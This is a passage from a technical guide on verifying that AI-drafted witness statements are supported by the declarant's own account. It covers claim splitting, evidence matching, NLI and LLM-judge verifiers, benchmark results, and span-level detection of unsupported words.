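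Splitters can also lose the links between facts. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examines cases in which splitting turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and lists missing causal, comparative and contrasting relationships among the errors. In the tenant's complaint about the boiler, a splitter could produce "my son fell ill" and drop "as a result", which was the unsupported part. A link between two facts therefore needs its own claim.

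### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

The evidence on whether splitting helps is mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small verifier of the same name, reports that splitting made almost no difference when GPT-4 was the verifier and had mixed effects on specialised verifiers. It also took two to four times as much computation, because each claim usually broke into two to four atomic facts. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

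Hu and colleagues found that the effect of splitting depends heavily on the verifier. On claims taken from Wikipedia, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% without splitting and between 71.1% and 76.8% with it, depending on the splitter. AlignScore, a weaker verifier, started at 54.8% and gained up to two points with two of the three splitters, but lost almost three with the other. They argue that smaller claims are easier to judge, which helps a weak verifier most, but each extra claim is another chance for an error. Part of that error came from searching for evidence separately for every claim. This should be less of a problem when checking a drafted statement, because the person's account is already available as the source.

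They also had a language model look for errors in the split and revise it. This raised balanced accuracy with FActScore's splitter from 57.9% to 67.0% on one set of chatbot answers, but the gain on a set of political claims was only half a percentage point.

Other researchers fit the splitter to the verifier. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a splitter to work with a particular verifier and reached an average balanced accuracy of 71.4% over six test settings, higher than the prompted splitters it was compared with. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that a verifier's confidence closely tracked its accuracy across datasets and claim sizes. A builder who can't train a model could therefore compare confidence at several claim sizes to guide the choice of size, without labelling any data.

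Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the results vary because researchers often split the claims without splitting the evidence. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 smaller claims, and had annotators mark the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. A language model then judged whether the rumours were true:

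| What the model received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 60.7% |
| Smaller claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 61.2% |
| Smaller claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 65.6% |
| Smaller claims with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 44.1% |
| Smaller claims with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 64.3% |

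A check used in practice won't have the correct verdicts, so the last two rows are the realistic ones. In those rows, matching made a 20-point difference. However, the 64.3% score varied by about six points between runs, so it is not reliably better than leaving the rumour whole.

These studies mostly test whether a text as a whole is supported or true. A reviewer of a statement needs to know which words to remove, which even a correct verdict on a long passage doesn't show. A verifier can also miss errors in long passages. When Oukelmoun and colleagues gave their verifier entire news summaries, it caught 52% of those containing an error. When they split the summaries into claims, it caught between 96% and 100%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 83% to around 60%. Some of the improvement came from their method of dividing up the source, and some from a rule that flags the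 summary as soon as one claim fails. Even so, splitting is worthwhile for statements, provided that the splitter keeps every word and the check matches each claim to its own evidence.

### The score matrix

Matching starts by cutting the account into passages, usually sentences. In an interview, each passage should contain a question and its answer. The check then builds a matrix with one row per claim and one column per passage. The entry *s*(*i*, *j*) is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how well passage *j* alone supports claim *i*.

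The matrix below has the four claims of sentence 3 as its rows, numbered as before, and the six sentences of the employee's account, A1 to A6, as its columns. The scores are invented, but a real verifier could produce something similar:

| Claim | A1: emailed on 3 March | A2: no reply | A3: late shift on 6 March | A4: told her in February about son | A5: two others moved | A6: upset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
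| 3a. Dana moved me three days after my email | 0.10 | 0.02 | **0.40** | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3b. She did so in retaliation | 0.05 | 0.08 | **0.25** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3c. Son at five | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.97** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3d. Dana knew this | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.70** | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The usual shortcut gives each claim the highest score in its row, max *s*(*i*, *j*) over all *j*, and flags the claim if that score falls below a threshold such as 0.5. This works for 3c, which rests on A4 alone. It also correctly flags 3b, because the closest passage to "in retaliation" is A3, which reports the shift change but gives no reason for it.

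The shortcut fails on 3a. The date of the email is in A1 and the date of the move is in A3, so neither passage supports "three days later" by itself. The best score in the row is therefore 0.40, and the check raises a false alarm. If the verifier receives A1 and A3 together, it can subtract one date from the other, and the score might rise to 0.95. Combining passages would not help 3b, because the account contains nothing about Dana's reasons.

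Claim 3d is already matched to the right passage, so better matching won't help. Whether that passage is enough to support the claim depends on the standard of support.

Several changes would help with claims like 3a:

- The check can give the verifier the two or three highest-scoring passages together. For 3a these are A3, A1 and A5, which include everything it needs.
- Before flagging a claim, the check can test it once more against the whole account, if the account is short enough.
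- The splitter can use the rest of the draft to turn "three days later" into "on 6 March", which A3 supports alone. But it then has to do the arithmetic correctly, and the reviewer should be able to see that it did.
- The check can cut the account into pieces of several sizes. Oukelmoun and colleagues divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, giving at most 31, and look for the one that best supports the claim. Halving the employee's account puts A1 and A3 in the same piece.

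Oukelmoun and colleagues also look for the piece that most strongly contradicts the claim, and subtract its score:

*score*(*c*) = max P(entailment | *k*, *c*) − max P(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

Here *c* is the claim, *k* ranges over the pieces, and the two maxima may come from different pieces. A claim that the source contradicts scores below zero. A claim that the source never mentions scores close to zero, and most added characterisation, including "in retaliation", is of this kind. On summaries of conversations, at most 22% of the method's flags were right, and the other methods tested there also did poorly. Anyone whose accounts are interview transcripts should test the matching on interviews before relying on it.

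The check should not average its claim scores into a score for the sentence. Hu and colleagues combined scores with the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low values, and passed anything above 0.5. With 3a at 0.95 after joint matching, sentence 3 gets 4 ÷ (1/0.95 + 1/0.25 + 1/0.97 + 1/0.70), or about 0.53, so it passes with "in retaliation" still in it.

### eTracer

eTracer is a system for tracing each part of an AI-written answer to the sentences it came from. Papernotes' *eTracer* summarises the first version, from January 2026, which had three steps:

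1. A language model breaks the answer into atomic claims.
2. The system finds the source sentences closest in meaning to each claim. It does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers.
3. A verifier judges whether each of those sentences supports or refutes the claim.

The result is a signed version of the score matrix, with positive entries for support and negative ones for contradiction. The second step saves time on a long source, but the sentences most similar to a claim may not be the ones that support it. For "Three days after my email, Dana moved me to the late shift", the closest sentences might be A3 and A5, because both are about people being moved. If the search stopped there, the verifier would not receive the date of the email.

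Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) abandoned this pipeline in the revised version, *ETRACER*. They argue that splitting introduces errors and produces units that don't match how people read. Their new model takes the whole answer and the whole source together and labels every pair of sentences +1 for support, −1 for contradiction or 0 for irrelevance. To train and test it, they built a set of 7,905 supporting and contradicting sentence pairs, based on answers in seven subject areas.

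They measured success with F1, which combines the share of the model's links that were right with the share of the true links it found. The model's F1 scores for support and contradiction averaged 82.4, against 71.2 for a similar model that judged each pair of sentences separately. Most of that gain came from contradictions, which rose from 70.0 to 89.2. Support rose only from 72.3 to 75.6, and the model still missed 31% of the supporting links. An added motive or intensifier usually has no basis in the account but doesn't contradict it, so a check on characterisation would benefit less than one might expect from the average score.

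Chu and colleagues also tested whether support depends on several sentences together. When they prevented the source sentences from influencing one another inside the model, its F1 for support fell by 18 points, to 57.5. They conclude that sentences often supply partial evidence that is sufficient only in combination. Claims like 3a do work that way, but the drop probably makes such claims look more common than they are. The model trained on separate pairs scored 72.3, so much of the drop may come from disabling interactions between sentences that the full model had learned to rely on.

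For statements, matching whole sentences can again hide unsupported wording. A3 and A4 both support parts of sentence 3, so its row would contain two positive labels and no sign that "in retaliation" lacks a source. Someone adapting the method could use a row for each claim instead of each sentence, but would need to test the model on claims.

Their user study is more directly relevant to the reviewer's screen, and suggests highlighting contradicting sentences as well as supporting ones. Thirty people decided whether to cite sentences from an answer unchanged. When the source contained both supporting and conflicting evidence, they correctly declined 27.9% of the time with the plain source beside the answer and 23.4% with the supporting sentences highlighted, a difference too small to be reliable. With the contradicting sentences highlighted as well, they correctly declined 51.9% of the time.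 Human annotators chose the highlights, so a real system with imperfect matching would probably help less.

For a claim about someone's motive, the check should therefore show the reviewer every passage about the same event, not just the nearest supporting one. In the employee's case, A5, about the two other moves, weakens the draft's claim of retaliation without contradicting it, so eTracer would presumably label it irrelevant.

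### Tracing a claim through notes and a transcript

Many drafts are not written directly from the account. A caseworker may interview the employee, write notes from the transcript and give only the notes to an AI system. Comparing the draft with the transcript will find an unsupported claim but won't show whether the caseworker or the AI system introduced it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method for tracing where such a claim was introduced. The method represents the process as a graph in which each text is a node, with an arrow from it to each text produced from it. Here the graph would run from transcript to notes to draft.

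VeriTrail takes each claim in the final text and works backwards:

1. It gives every sentence of the preceding text an identification number and asks a language model for the numbers of those that strongly imply the claim is true or false. It discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent evidence.
2. A language model judges the claim on all the selected evidence together as fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. Evidence from two passages can therefore count jointly.
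3. The method repeats both steps one text further back, until it reaches the original source or has received a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

Suppose the caseworker's notes read: "Emailed Dana 3 March re leave. Moved to late shift 6 March in retaliation. Upset." The notes support the draft's "in retaliation", but the transcript does not. VeriTrail places the error at the last text that still supported the claim, which here is the notes, so the caseworker added the motive and the AI system repeated it. Neither the notes nor the transcript supports "severely distressed", so the system added it when writing the draft. The caseworker can correct their notes in the first case and may want to change the prompt in the second.

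The number of failures VeriTrail allows before it stops affects false alarms. Suppose the draft includes a detail missing from the notes, that Dana is the employee's manager, perhaps because the AI system guessed it. If VeriTrail stops after one failure, it flags "my manager" as unsupported. If it allows two, it continues to the transcript, finds "my manager, Dana" and passes the claim. With only two earlier texts to search, allowing two failures adds very little work.

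Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on summaries of 22 books and on answers drawn from a large collection of news articles, and it detected unsupported claims better than the methods they compared it with. Language models wrote all the intermediate texts in those tests. The procedure should work equally well with a person's notes, but nobody appears to have tested it on witness statements. VeriTrail uses Claimify to extract the claims, so it may discard "severely" before the tracing begins. Replacing Claimify with a splitter that keeps the draft's exact words would avoid this.

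## Testing whether the account supports each claim

Once each claim has been matched with the relevant passages of the account, a verifier judges whether those passages are enough to support it. Three kinds of verifier are common: natural language inference models, which classify the relation between two texts; small models trained to score how well a text supports a claim; and general language models that follow written instructions and return a verdict.

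In the employee's account, "She didn't reply" supports the draft's claim that "Dana did not respond to my request". The account supports only part of the claim "Dana moved me to the late shift in retaliation", because it reports the move but gives no reason for it. The scores shown for these claims are invented.

### The decision rule

Most verifiers return a number, and the check needs a rule that turns it into a decision. Let *E* be the passages matched to claim *c*, and *M*(*E*, *c*) the verifier's score. Then:

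*c* counts as supported if *M*(*E*, *c*) > *t*; otherwise the check flags *c*

Here *t* is the threshold. *MiniCheck* sets it at the midpoint of the range, which is 0.5 for most verifiers, and notes that scores tend to fall near the two ends, so small changes to *t* have little effect. A large increase, say to 0.9, will catch more unsupported claims but also raise more false alarms.

A score of 0.5 does not mean that the claim has an even chance of being supported. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested Jev, a commercial verifier that returns a probability with each verdict. Of the claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, human annotators had marked 29% as supported. So the builder should choose the threshold *t* by running the verifier on labelled claims, then check its performance at that threshold on different claims. Do Rosario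 and Atef also tuned a threshold for passing claims from Jev to a more expensive model. Using the same 495 claims for tuning and scoring overstated balanced accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Natural language inference

*From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) describes natural language inference (NLI) as deciding how a "hypothesis" relates to a "premise". The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or leave it undetermined (neutral). In this check, the premise is a passage of the account and the hypothesis is a claim from the draft.

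An NLI model takes both texts together, so it can relate each word of the claim to each word of the passage. Its last layer produces one number for each of the three labels, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The model learns from labelled pairs of texts. In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) adapted a widely used version of DeBERTa-v3 to their own task. That version had already been trained on 885,242 labelled pairs, and it is small enough for an ordinary graphics card.

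Such a model might produce the scores below for the employee's draft. The third claim is not in the draft but illustrates a contradiction.

| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana did not respond to my request | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Dana moved me to the late shift in retaliation | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Dana replied the same day | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The check uses the entailment column as *M*. With *t* set to 0.5, it passes the claim that Dana did not respond and flags the other two.

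Early NLI models worked on pairs of single sentences, so they were awkward to use on documents. SummaC, published in 2022, addressed this by scoring each sentence of a summary against every sentence of the source and keeping the highest score. This shortcut failed on "three days after my email". *MiniCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 67.9% for the simpler version of SummaC on LLM-AggreFact, the main public test of verifiers, where guessing would score 50%. SummaC now serves mostly as a baseline for newer systems.

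### Why added characterisation is usually neutral

The employee's account doesn't say whether the move was retaliation, so the draft's claim that it was doesn't contradict the account. The same is true of "severely" and "discriminatory", and of "as a result" in the tenant's complaint. These claims are neutral, meaning that the account neither supports nor contradicts them. A check that flags only claims with a high contradiction score will catch "Dana replied the same day" but miss "in retaliation".

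Under some published instructions, an AI judge should not mark a claim as a hallucination (content that an AI system makes up) just because it is absent from the reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that counts a claim as a hallucination only if the reference answer explicitly contradicts it, the answer contradicts itself, or a specific detail is false. That is reasonable for marking answers to general knowledge questions, where an extra correct detail does no harm, but not for checking a witness statement, where the problem is detail that the person's account doesn't contain.

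*HalluPeer* (2026), a test based on reviews of scientific papers, uses a prompt that requires factual claims to have support but instructs the judge to ignore tone and not to treat subjective judgements as hallucinations. The judge would therefore probably pass "callous". Anyone who borrows a prompt or buys a verifier should check what it counts as an error before trusting a clean result.

Neutral and contradicted claims should both be treated as unsupported, as *MiniCheck* does, but the reviewer should still see which is which. A contradiction usually means the draft has a fact wrong, which the reviewer can correct from the account. The account neither supports nor contradicts a neutral claim, so the reviewer has to delete the words or ask the declarant an open question.

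### Small models trained for the task

AlignScore and MiniCheck are small models that return a single score for how well a text supports a claim. AlignScore has 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from several related language tasks. MiniCheck's developers used about 35,000 examples, but they designed many of them around the mistakes of earlier verifiers, which often overlooked one fact among several in a sentence or failed to combine information from different parts of a document.

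Real errors with human labels were too scarce to train on, so *MiniCheck* describes two ways of making synthetic ones. One starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words. The document and the claim become a supported example.
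4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. If a further check finds that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the new document and the claim become an unsupported example.
5. The procedure merges the atomic facts into smaller claims and pairs these with the documents too. The same claim can then appear as supported with one document and unsupported with another.

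The claim "Dana moved me to the late shift three days after my email" would depend on two sentences in the account, one giving the date of the email and the other the date of the move. If either sentence is missing, the account no longer supports the claim, so the model has to learn to find both.

The other method starts from documents written by people to make the training texts more realistic. It divides a document into three parts and has GPT-4 summarise each part in a sentence. It then deletes the sentences of each part one at a time and checks which facts in the summary still follow from what is left. It also tests each summary against the other two parts, which may support it less directly.

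Together these methods produced 14,000 synthetic examples. MiniCheck added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing set of difficult NLI pairs, and relabelled both neutral and contradiction as unsupported. Its best model, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters and scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Further training AlignScore's model on the 14,000 synthetic examples alone raised its score to 72.7%, so the data accounted for much of the improvement.

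Given the employee's whole account, a model like this might return 0.97 for "Dana did not respond to my request" and 0.15 for the claim about retaliation. The account supports the move but not the motive, and a single low score for the combined claim doesn't show this. If the splitter has separated the two, the model can return 0.98 for the move and 0.08 for the motive.

Both methods create unsupported examples by removing evidence from the document, not by adding a word such as "deliberately" to a supported claim. MiniCheck's training should therefore help it detect when a fact is missing from the document, but is less likely to help it detect a single unsupported adverb. A builder should test that separately, using pairs of claims that differ only in the added word.

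### General language models as judges

A general language model needs no special training for this job. The builder writes instructions, adds the claim and the evidence, and asks for a verdict. In a published prompt, do Rosario and Atef tell GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, to accept a claim only if the evidence "explicitly states or directly entails every materially important part" of it. Astra must reject the claim if any such part is missing, contradicted or too broad, has the wrong number, date or name, or adds a cause or detail without support. It must use only the supplied evidence and reply with a single verdict.

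Under these instructions, Astra should accept that Dana did not respond and reject "in retaliation" as an unsupported cause. It is less certain to reject "severely", because the judge could decide that an intensifier isn't "materially important", as is often true in a news summary. For a signed statement, the prompt should require a source for every word that adds meaning, and should specifically name motives, legal labels, intensifiers and evaluative words. It should also state the limits on background knowledge for such statements.

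The main advantage of a judge over a small trained model is that a builder can instruct the judge to require stronger evidence for "Dana knew" than for "Dana did not respond". The small model's standard of support comes from its training labels, and a builder can move its threshold but can't give it such an instruction.

A judge may not have an adjustable threshold. OpenAI's interface does not return the probabilities behind Astra's answers, so a builder can make Astra stricter only by rewording the prompt. Running a judge several times and counting the verdicts gives a rough score if its answers vary. Schopf and colleagues ran GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ten times on each claim and took the majority answer.

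In 2026 several companies released decision models, including Jev, which combine some features of both approaches. The builder supplies a question, a fixed list of answers and written criteria, and the model returns a probability for each answer without generating text. For the phrase "in retaliation", it might return 0.08 for "supported" and 0.92 for "not supported". The builder can adjust the criteria and the threshold.

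### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 sets of claims, each claim paired with a source document and a human judgement of whether the document supports it. The sources include news articles, interviews, meetings, Wikipedia and web pages. AI systems wrote nearly all the claims, and the errors are their own rather than planted by researchers. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators labelled all 11 sets. They worked in separate projects, so the standard of support may differ somewhat between sets. Contradictions are rare, as *MiniCheck* notes, so most of the unsupported claims are neutral. This makes the benchmark more relevant to added characterisation than a test made up mainly of contradictions, such as wrong dates, would be.

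The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy for each of the 11 sets, then takes the plain average. The 358 claims about Wikipedia citations therefore count as much as the 16,371 in RAGTruth, the largest set.

The table below shows how scores have risen. The four earliest come from *MiniCheck* and are averages over ten sets, from before RAGTruth was added. The score for a larger successor to MiniCheck comes from Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*, and the score for Qwen3-32B, a general model, comes from *HalluGuard* (2025). The rest come from *GauntletScore* by Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who last checked the leaderboard on 15 November 2026.

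| Verifier | Kind | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC (simpler version) | NLI | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | Small trained model | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | Small trained model | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | General model as judge | 75.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Small trained model | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | General model as judge | 77.6% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 78.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 78.7% |
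| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 78.7% |
| Clef | Decision model | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Combination of three models | 79.5% |

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. Their system checks each claim with two decision models, and also uses a general model unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence. It counts evidence against a claim only when two of the three models agree. The 95% confidence interval for the system's score runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. This range covers the scores of the top five decision models except d1-ultra, whose 78.5% is at the edge. Differences this small are a poor reason to choose one verifier over another.

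The best score has also risen only about two points since Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B led the table in 2024, even though general models have improved greatly since then. Contested labels may partly explain this. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by specialists, all the leading systems score between 59% and 61%.

Verifiers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can make very different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared the components of their unnamed system on a sample of 2,992 claims. One decision model caught 68% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78.7%. The general model caught 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 20% of supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 79.6%.

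Do Rosario and Atef, whose company sells claim checking, found the same pattern with named models. On 495 claims from the benchmark's development set, Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.8%, a difference too small to rank them. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted only 14%. Astra also raised more false alarms, flagging about 27% of the supported claims against 18% for Jev, as calculated from their figures. At those rates, in a draft with 36 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, Astra would raise about ten false alarms and Jev six or seven, and each would catch about three of the unsupported claims.

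For a signed statement, a higher catch rate is usually worth some extra reading. In either case, the builder needs to know both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, because balanced accuracy combines them into a single number.

These tests contain few first-person accounts, so their scores are not a reliable forecast for witness statements. The nearest material in LLM-AggreFact is TofuEval, which has AI-written summaries of broadcast interviews and meetings. On the interviews, the two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson used caught 47% and 43% of unsupported claims, and their combined system caught 58%. On the meetings, the figures were 65%, 61% and 73%. A summary of a broadcast interview differs from a first-person statement, but spoken accounts will probably be harder to check than the headline scores suggest.

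### SciHal 2025

The SciHal 2025 competition tested whether a verifier can separate an addition from a contradiction, which LLM-AggreFact doesn't test. Its organisers, Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025), describe it in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*. They took 4,592 claims from answers that Scopus AI, a research assistant, gave to 488 scientific questions. They had a language model introduce errors into 65% of the claims, and specialists then labelled the results against abstracts of the cited papers.

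In the first task, systems had to label each claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable. The guidelines give an example of an unverifiable claim: the source reports rain and wind, and the claim says the rain is causing widespread flooding. Writing "in retaliation" when the account reports only a change of shift is very similar.

In the second task, systems had to identify the kind of error. An unverifiable claim could be unrelated to the source, or related but not covered by it. A contradiction could be a wrong name, a wrong number, a reversed meaning, a missing condition or a misinterpretation.

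Misinterpretation includes overstatement, such as claiming that exercise eliminates a risk when the source reports that it reduces the risk. In SciHal, some intensifiers would therefore probably count as contradictions, whereas an NLI model might label them neutral. If a check flags both labels, there is no need to decide which one is correct.

The competition scored teams by weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label, giving common labels more weight. The best of the 11 teams scored 0.62 on the first task, and no team exceeded 0.47 on the second. Naming the error is evidently much harder than noticing it, so a reviewer should treat an automatic label such as "motive" as a suggestion.

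The specialists also found it hard to judge whether claims were supported. About half the claims went to a second specialist because the first had disagreed with a language model's label. On these difficult claims, the two specialists agreed only 55% of the time. Of the 611 claims that the second called unverifiable, the first had called 254 entailed and only 234 unverifiable. A third specialist settled the disagreements.

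Galimzianova and colleagues entered a DeBERTa model they had trained further on the competition's data, and broke down its errors on 360 claims held back from training. The model wrongly accepted 29 of the 89 unverifiable claims (33%) as entailed, but only 17 of the 137 contradicted ones (12%). This is direct evidence that a verifier can be much better at catching a wrong fact than an added one. A test of a verifier for statements should report the catch rate for additions separately, since a single overall figure would hide this weakness.

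The winning team, Schopf and colleagues, combined three NLI models by majority vote. On the part of the test used during the competition, they scored 0.60, compared with 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model working from a prompt, and 0.43 for GPT-4o. These scores suggest that NLI models do better than judges, but they depend on labels that Schopf and colleagues found to be inconsistent. Specialists had marked very similar claims differently. They sometimes labelled information missing from the source "unverifiable" and sometimes "contradicted", with almost the same justification. They also counted some claims as entailed although the source only implied them.

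The judges followed the definitions in the prompt and lost points whenever the specialists had departed from those definitions. The trained models had learned the specialists' habits from examples. Following the written definition is an advantage when checking a signed statement, so SciHal probably understates how useful a judge would be. Both general models are also far weaker than those of late 2026.

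Training an NLI model in the same way would require labelled statements. Li and colleagues report that each claim took an average of seven minutes to annotate. At that rate, one person would need about 420 hours to label a training set the size of SciHal's (3,592 claims). Most builders will do better to start with an existing verifier and spend fewer hours on a good test set.

### Cost, privacy and repeatability

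Cost was once a strong argument for small models, and it still matters to a company that checks millions of chatbot answers, but it matters very little to a solicitor with one statement. In 2024, checking 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4. The gap is still wide. Do Rosario and Atef calculated list prices of about $0.05 per thousand claims for Jev and $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, checking a statement with 40 claims with Astra would cost only 36 cents if the evidence were as long as theirs. A long interview might require giving Astra ten times as much text with every claim, which would bring the total to between $3 and $4.

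Privacy is likely to matter more, because a victim's interview or an employee's grievance may contain medical details, addresses and the names of children. The builder has to send the account to an outside company to use Astra or Jev, and a system like GauntletScore sends it to as many as three. But NLI models and MiniCheck can run on the builder's own computer. Bespoke Labs says its 7-billion-parameter model runs comfortably on a consumer laptop and takes about 200 milliseconds per check on a modern graphics card.

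A builder who can't send accounts to an outside service, but wants to give the verifier a written standard, can run an open-weight general model on a private server. One such model, Qwen3-32B, scores within two points of the best on LLM-AggreFact. Newer open-weight models may do better.

If a party challenges a flag in court, someone may need to reproduce it. A small model with fixed weights and a fixed threshold should give the same score again, apart from tiny differences between machines. Hosted models are less predictable. When Do Rosario and Atef ran Jev twice on the same 495 claims, 7 verdicts changed. Astra gave identical verdicts in two runs on 411 claims, but these were the ones it could answer briefly, and the harder claims were not tested this way.

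Verdicts also vary with the wording of the prompt. When Do Rosario and Atef added "names the wrong entity" to Astra's list of errors, 9 of the 495 verdicts changed. Seven of the nine moved towards "supported", although the new words gave Astra an extra reason to reject claims. Some of the changes may have been due to chance, but a builder who edits the prompt should run the whole test set again.

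Providers also change and withdraw their models. Hobbs and Hinson used dated model versions but still warn that an exact rerun may become impossible. The check should save the model's version, the full prompt, the threshold, the passages it supplied and the verdict on every claim, including those it passed. If the provider has retired the model by the time of the trial, that record will be the only way to find out why the check accepted a word.

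## Marking the exact words that have no source

If the check only gives a verdict on a whole claim, the reviewer still has to find the words to delete. Suppose it highlights all of "I was left severely distressed by this discriminatory treatment". The reviewer may delete the sentence, and with it the employee's evidence that they were upset. Or the reviewer may remember that the employee was upset and dismiss the flag. Both mistakes are less likely if the check marks only "severely" and "discriminatory".

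Splitting the draft into claims doesn't fully solve this, because one claim can mix supported and unsupported wording. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) divided AI-written texts into units smaller than claims. For 27% of the words that named an event, mostly verbs, the source supported only some of the details attached to the word.

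### Labelling every token

A token classifier takes the account and the draft together and estimates the probability that each token of the draft (a word or part of a word) is unsupported. Training one requires drafts in which people have marked the unsupported words. The usual source is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of nearly 18,000 responses by six language models. The models had answered questions from web passages, summarised news articles and described restaurants and bars from business records. Two people marked the unsupported spans in each response, and a third review followed if their markings differed considerably. According to *CORTEX* (2026), no other public dataset of this kind has human marking fine enough for tests on single tokens.

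RAGTruth's annotation rules suit statements fairly well. Annotators marked details missing from the source even if they might be true, such as the name of a local officer. Two of the four error categories also come close to added characterisation. One covers inferred details, insights and sentiments, and the other covers terms that change the implication or severity of the original. The detectors that Niu and colleagues tested found less of this subtle material than of the evident errors.

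LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained on this data, works as follows:

1. It joins the source, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. A model with 150 million or 396 million parameters computes a representation of each token that takes the surrounding text into account.
3. A final layer turns the representation of each answer token into a probability that the token is unsupported.
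4. The program flags tokens above 0.5 and merges neighbouring flagged tokens into a span.

In the employee's sentence about distress, the model might give "severely" 0.83, "distressed" 0.31, "discriminatory" 0.91 and every other word less than 0.5. The check would then mark "severely" and "discriminatory" separately. If "distressed" had scored 0.52, the check would have marked "severely distressed" as one phrase. A long interview will not fit into 4,096 tokens, so the builder would have to supply only the passages matched to each claim.

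Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, use a model of about the same size differently. Their program replaces a word of the draft with a blank and compares the blank with every token of the source. If the best match is weak, the source gives the model little basis for predicting the word, and the program flags it. For example, nothing in the employee's account would help the model fill the blank in "She ___ ignored my request" with "deliberately". The comparison also identifies the closest token in the source, so each flag points to a place in the account.

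One of the two researchers checked 700 words by hand. Yamada and Arase's model had flagged 59 of 71 added words (83%), but only 9 of 41 words that contradicted the source (22%). The DeBERTa verifier that Galimzianova and colleagues tested on scientific claims had the opposite weakness, so the two kinds of model could complement each other. Yamada and Arase's model also wrongly flagged 74 of the 588 supported words (13%). At that rate, a draft with 200 supported content words would have about 25 mistaken marks. It would be safer to run such a model only on claims a verifier has already rejected.

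### Span F1

Researchers usually score marked spans by counting characters. Let *S* be the set of character positions that people marked as unsupported, and *Ŝ* the set that the check marked:

*P* = |*Ŝ* ∩ *S*| / |*Ŝ*|

*R* = |*Ŝ* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|

span F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Precision, *P*, is the share of the text marked by the check that was unsupported. Recall, *R*, is the share of the unsupported text that the check marked.

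Suppose people marked only "severely", which has 8 characters, and the check marked "severely distressed", which has 19 with the space. Recall is 8/8, or 1, but precision is 8/19, or 0.42, so span F1 is 0.59. The extra word lowers the score by 41 points, although a reviewer would hardly mind it. If the unsupported span were 80 characters long, the same extra word would leave span F1 at 0.94. Intensifiers and motives are often only a few words long, and Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOPO* that an error of one token in a span that short can reduce the score from 1.0 to 0.2.

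Very different errors can also produce similar scores. The unsupported words in "She deliberately ignored my request." are "deliberately ignored", which is 20 characters. A flag on "deliberately" alone scores 0.75 but leaves "ignored" unmarked. A flag on the whole 36-character sentence scores 0.71, and the reviewer still has to work out which words are unsupported. A builder should therefore also report how many unsupported spans the check missed completely, how many it marked only in part, and how many supported words it marked.

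The table gives character-level results on RAGTruth. The GPT-4-turbo figures come from Niu and colleagues, and the rest come from Dong and colleagues. SOPO, Dong and colleagues' own system, is a 4-billion-parameter language model trained specifically to mark spans.

| System | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 18.4% | 60.9% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
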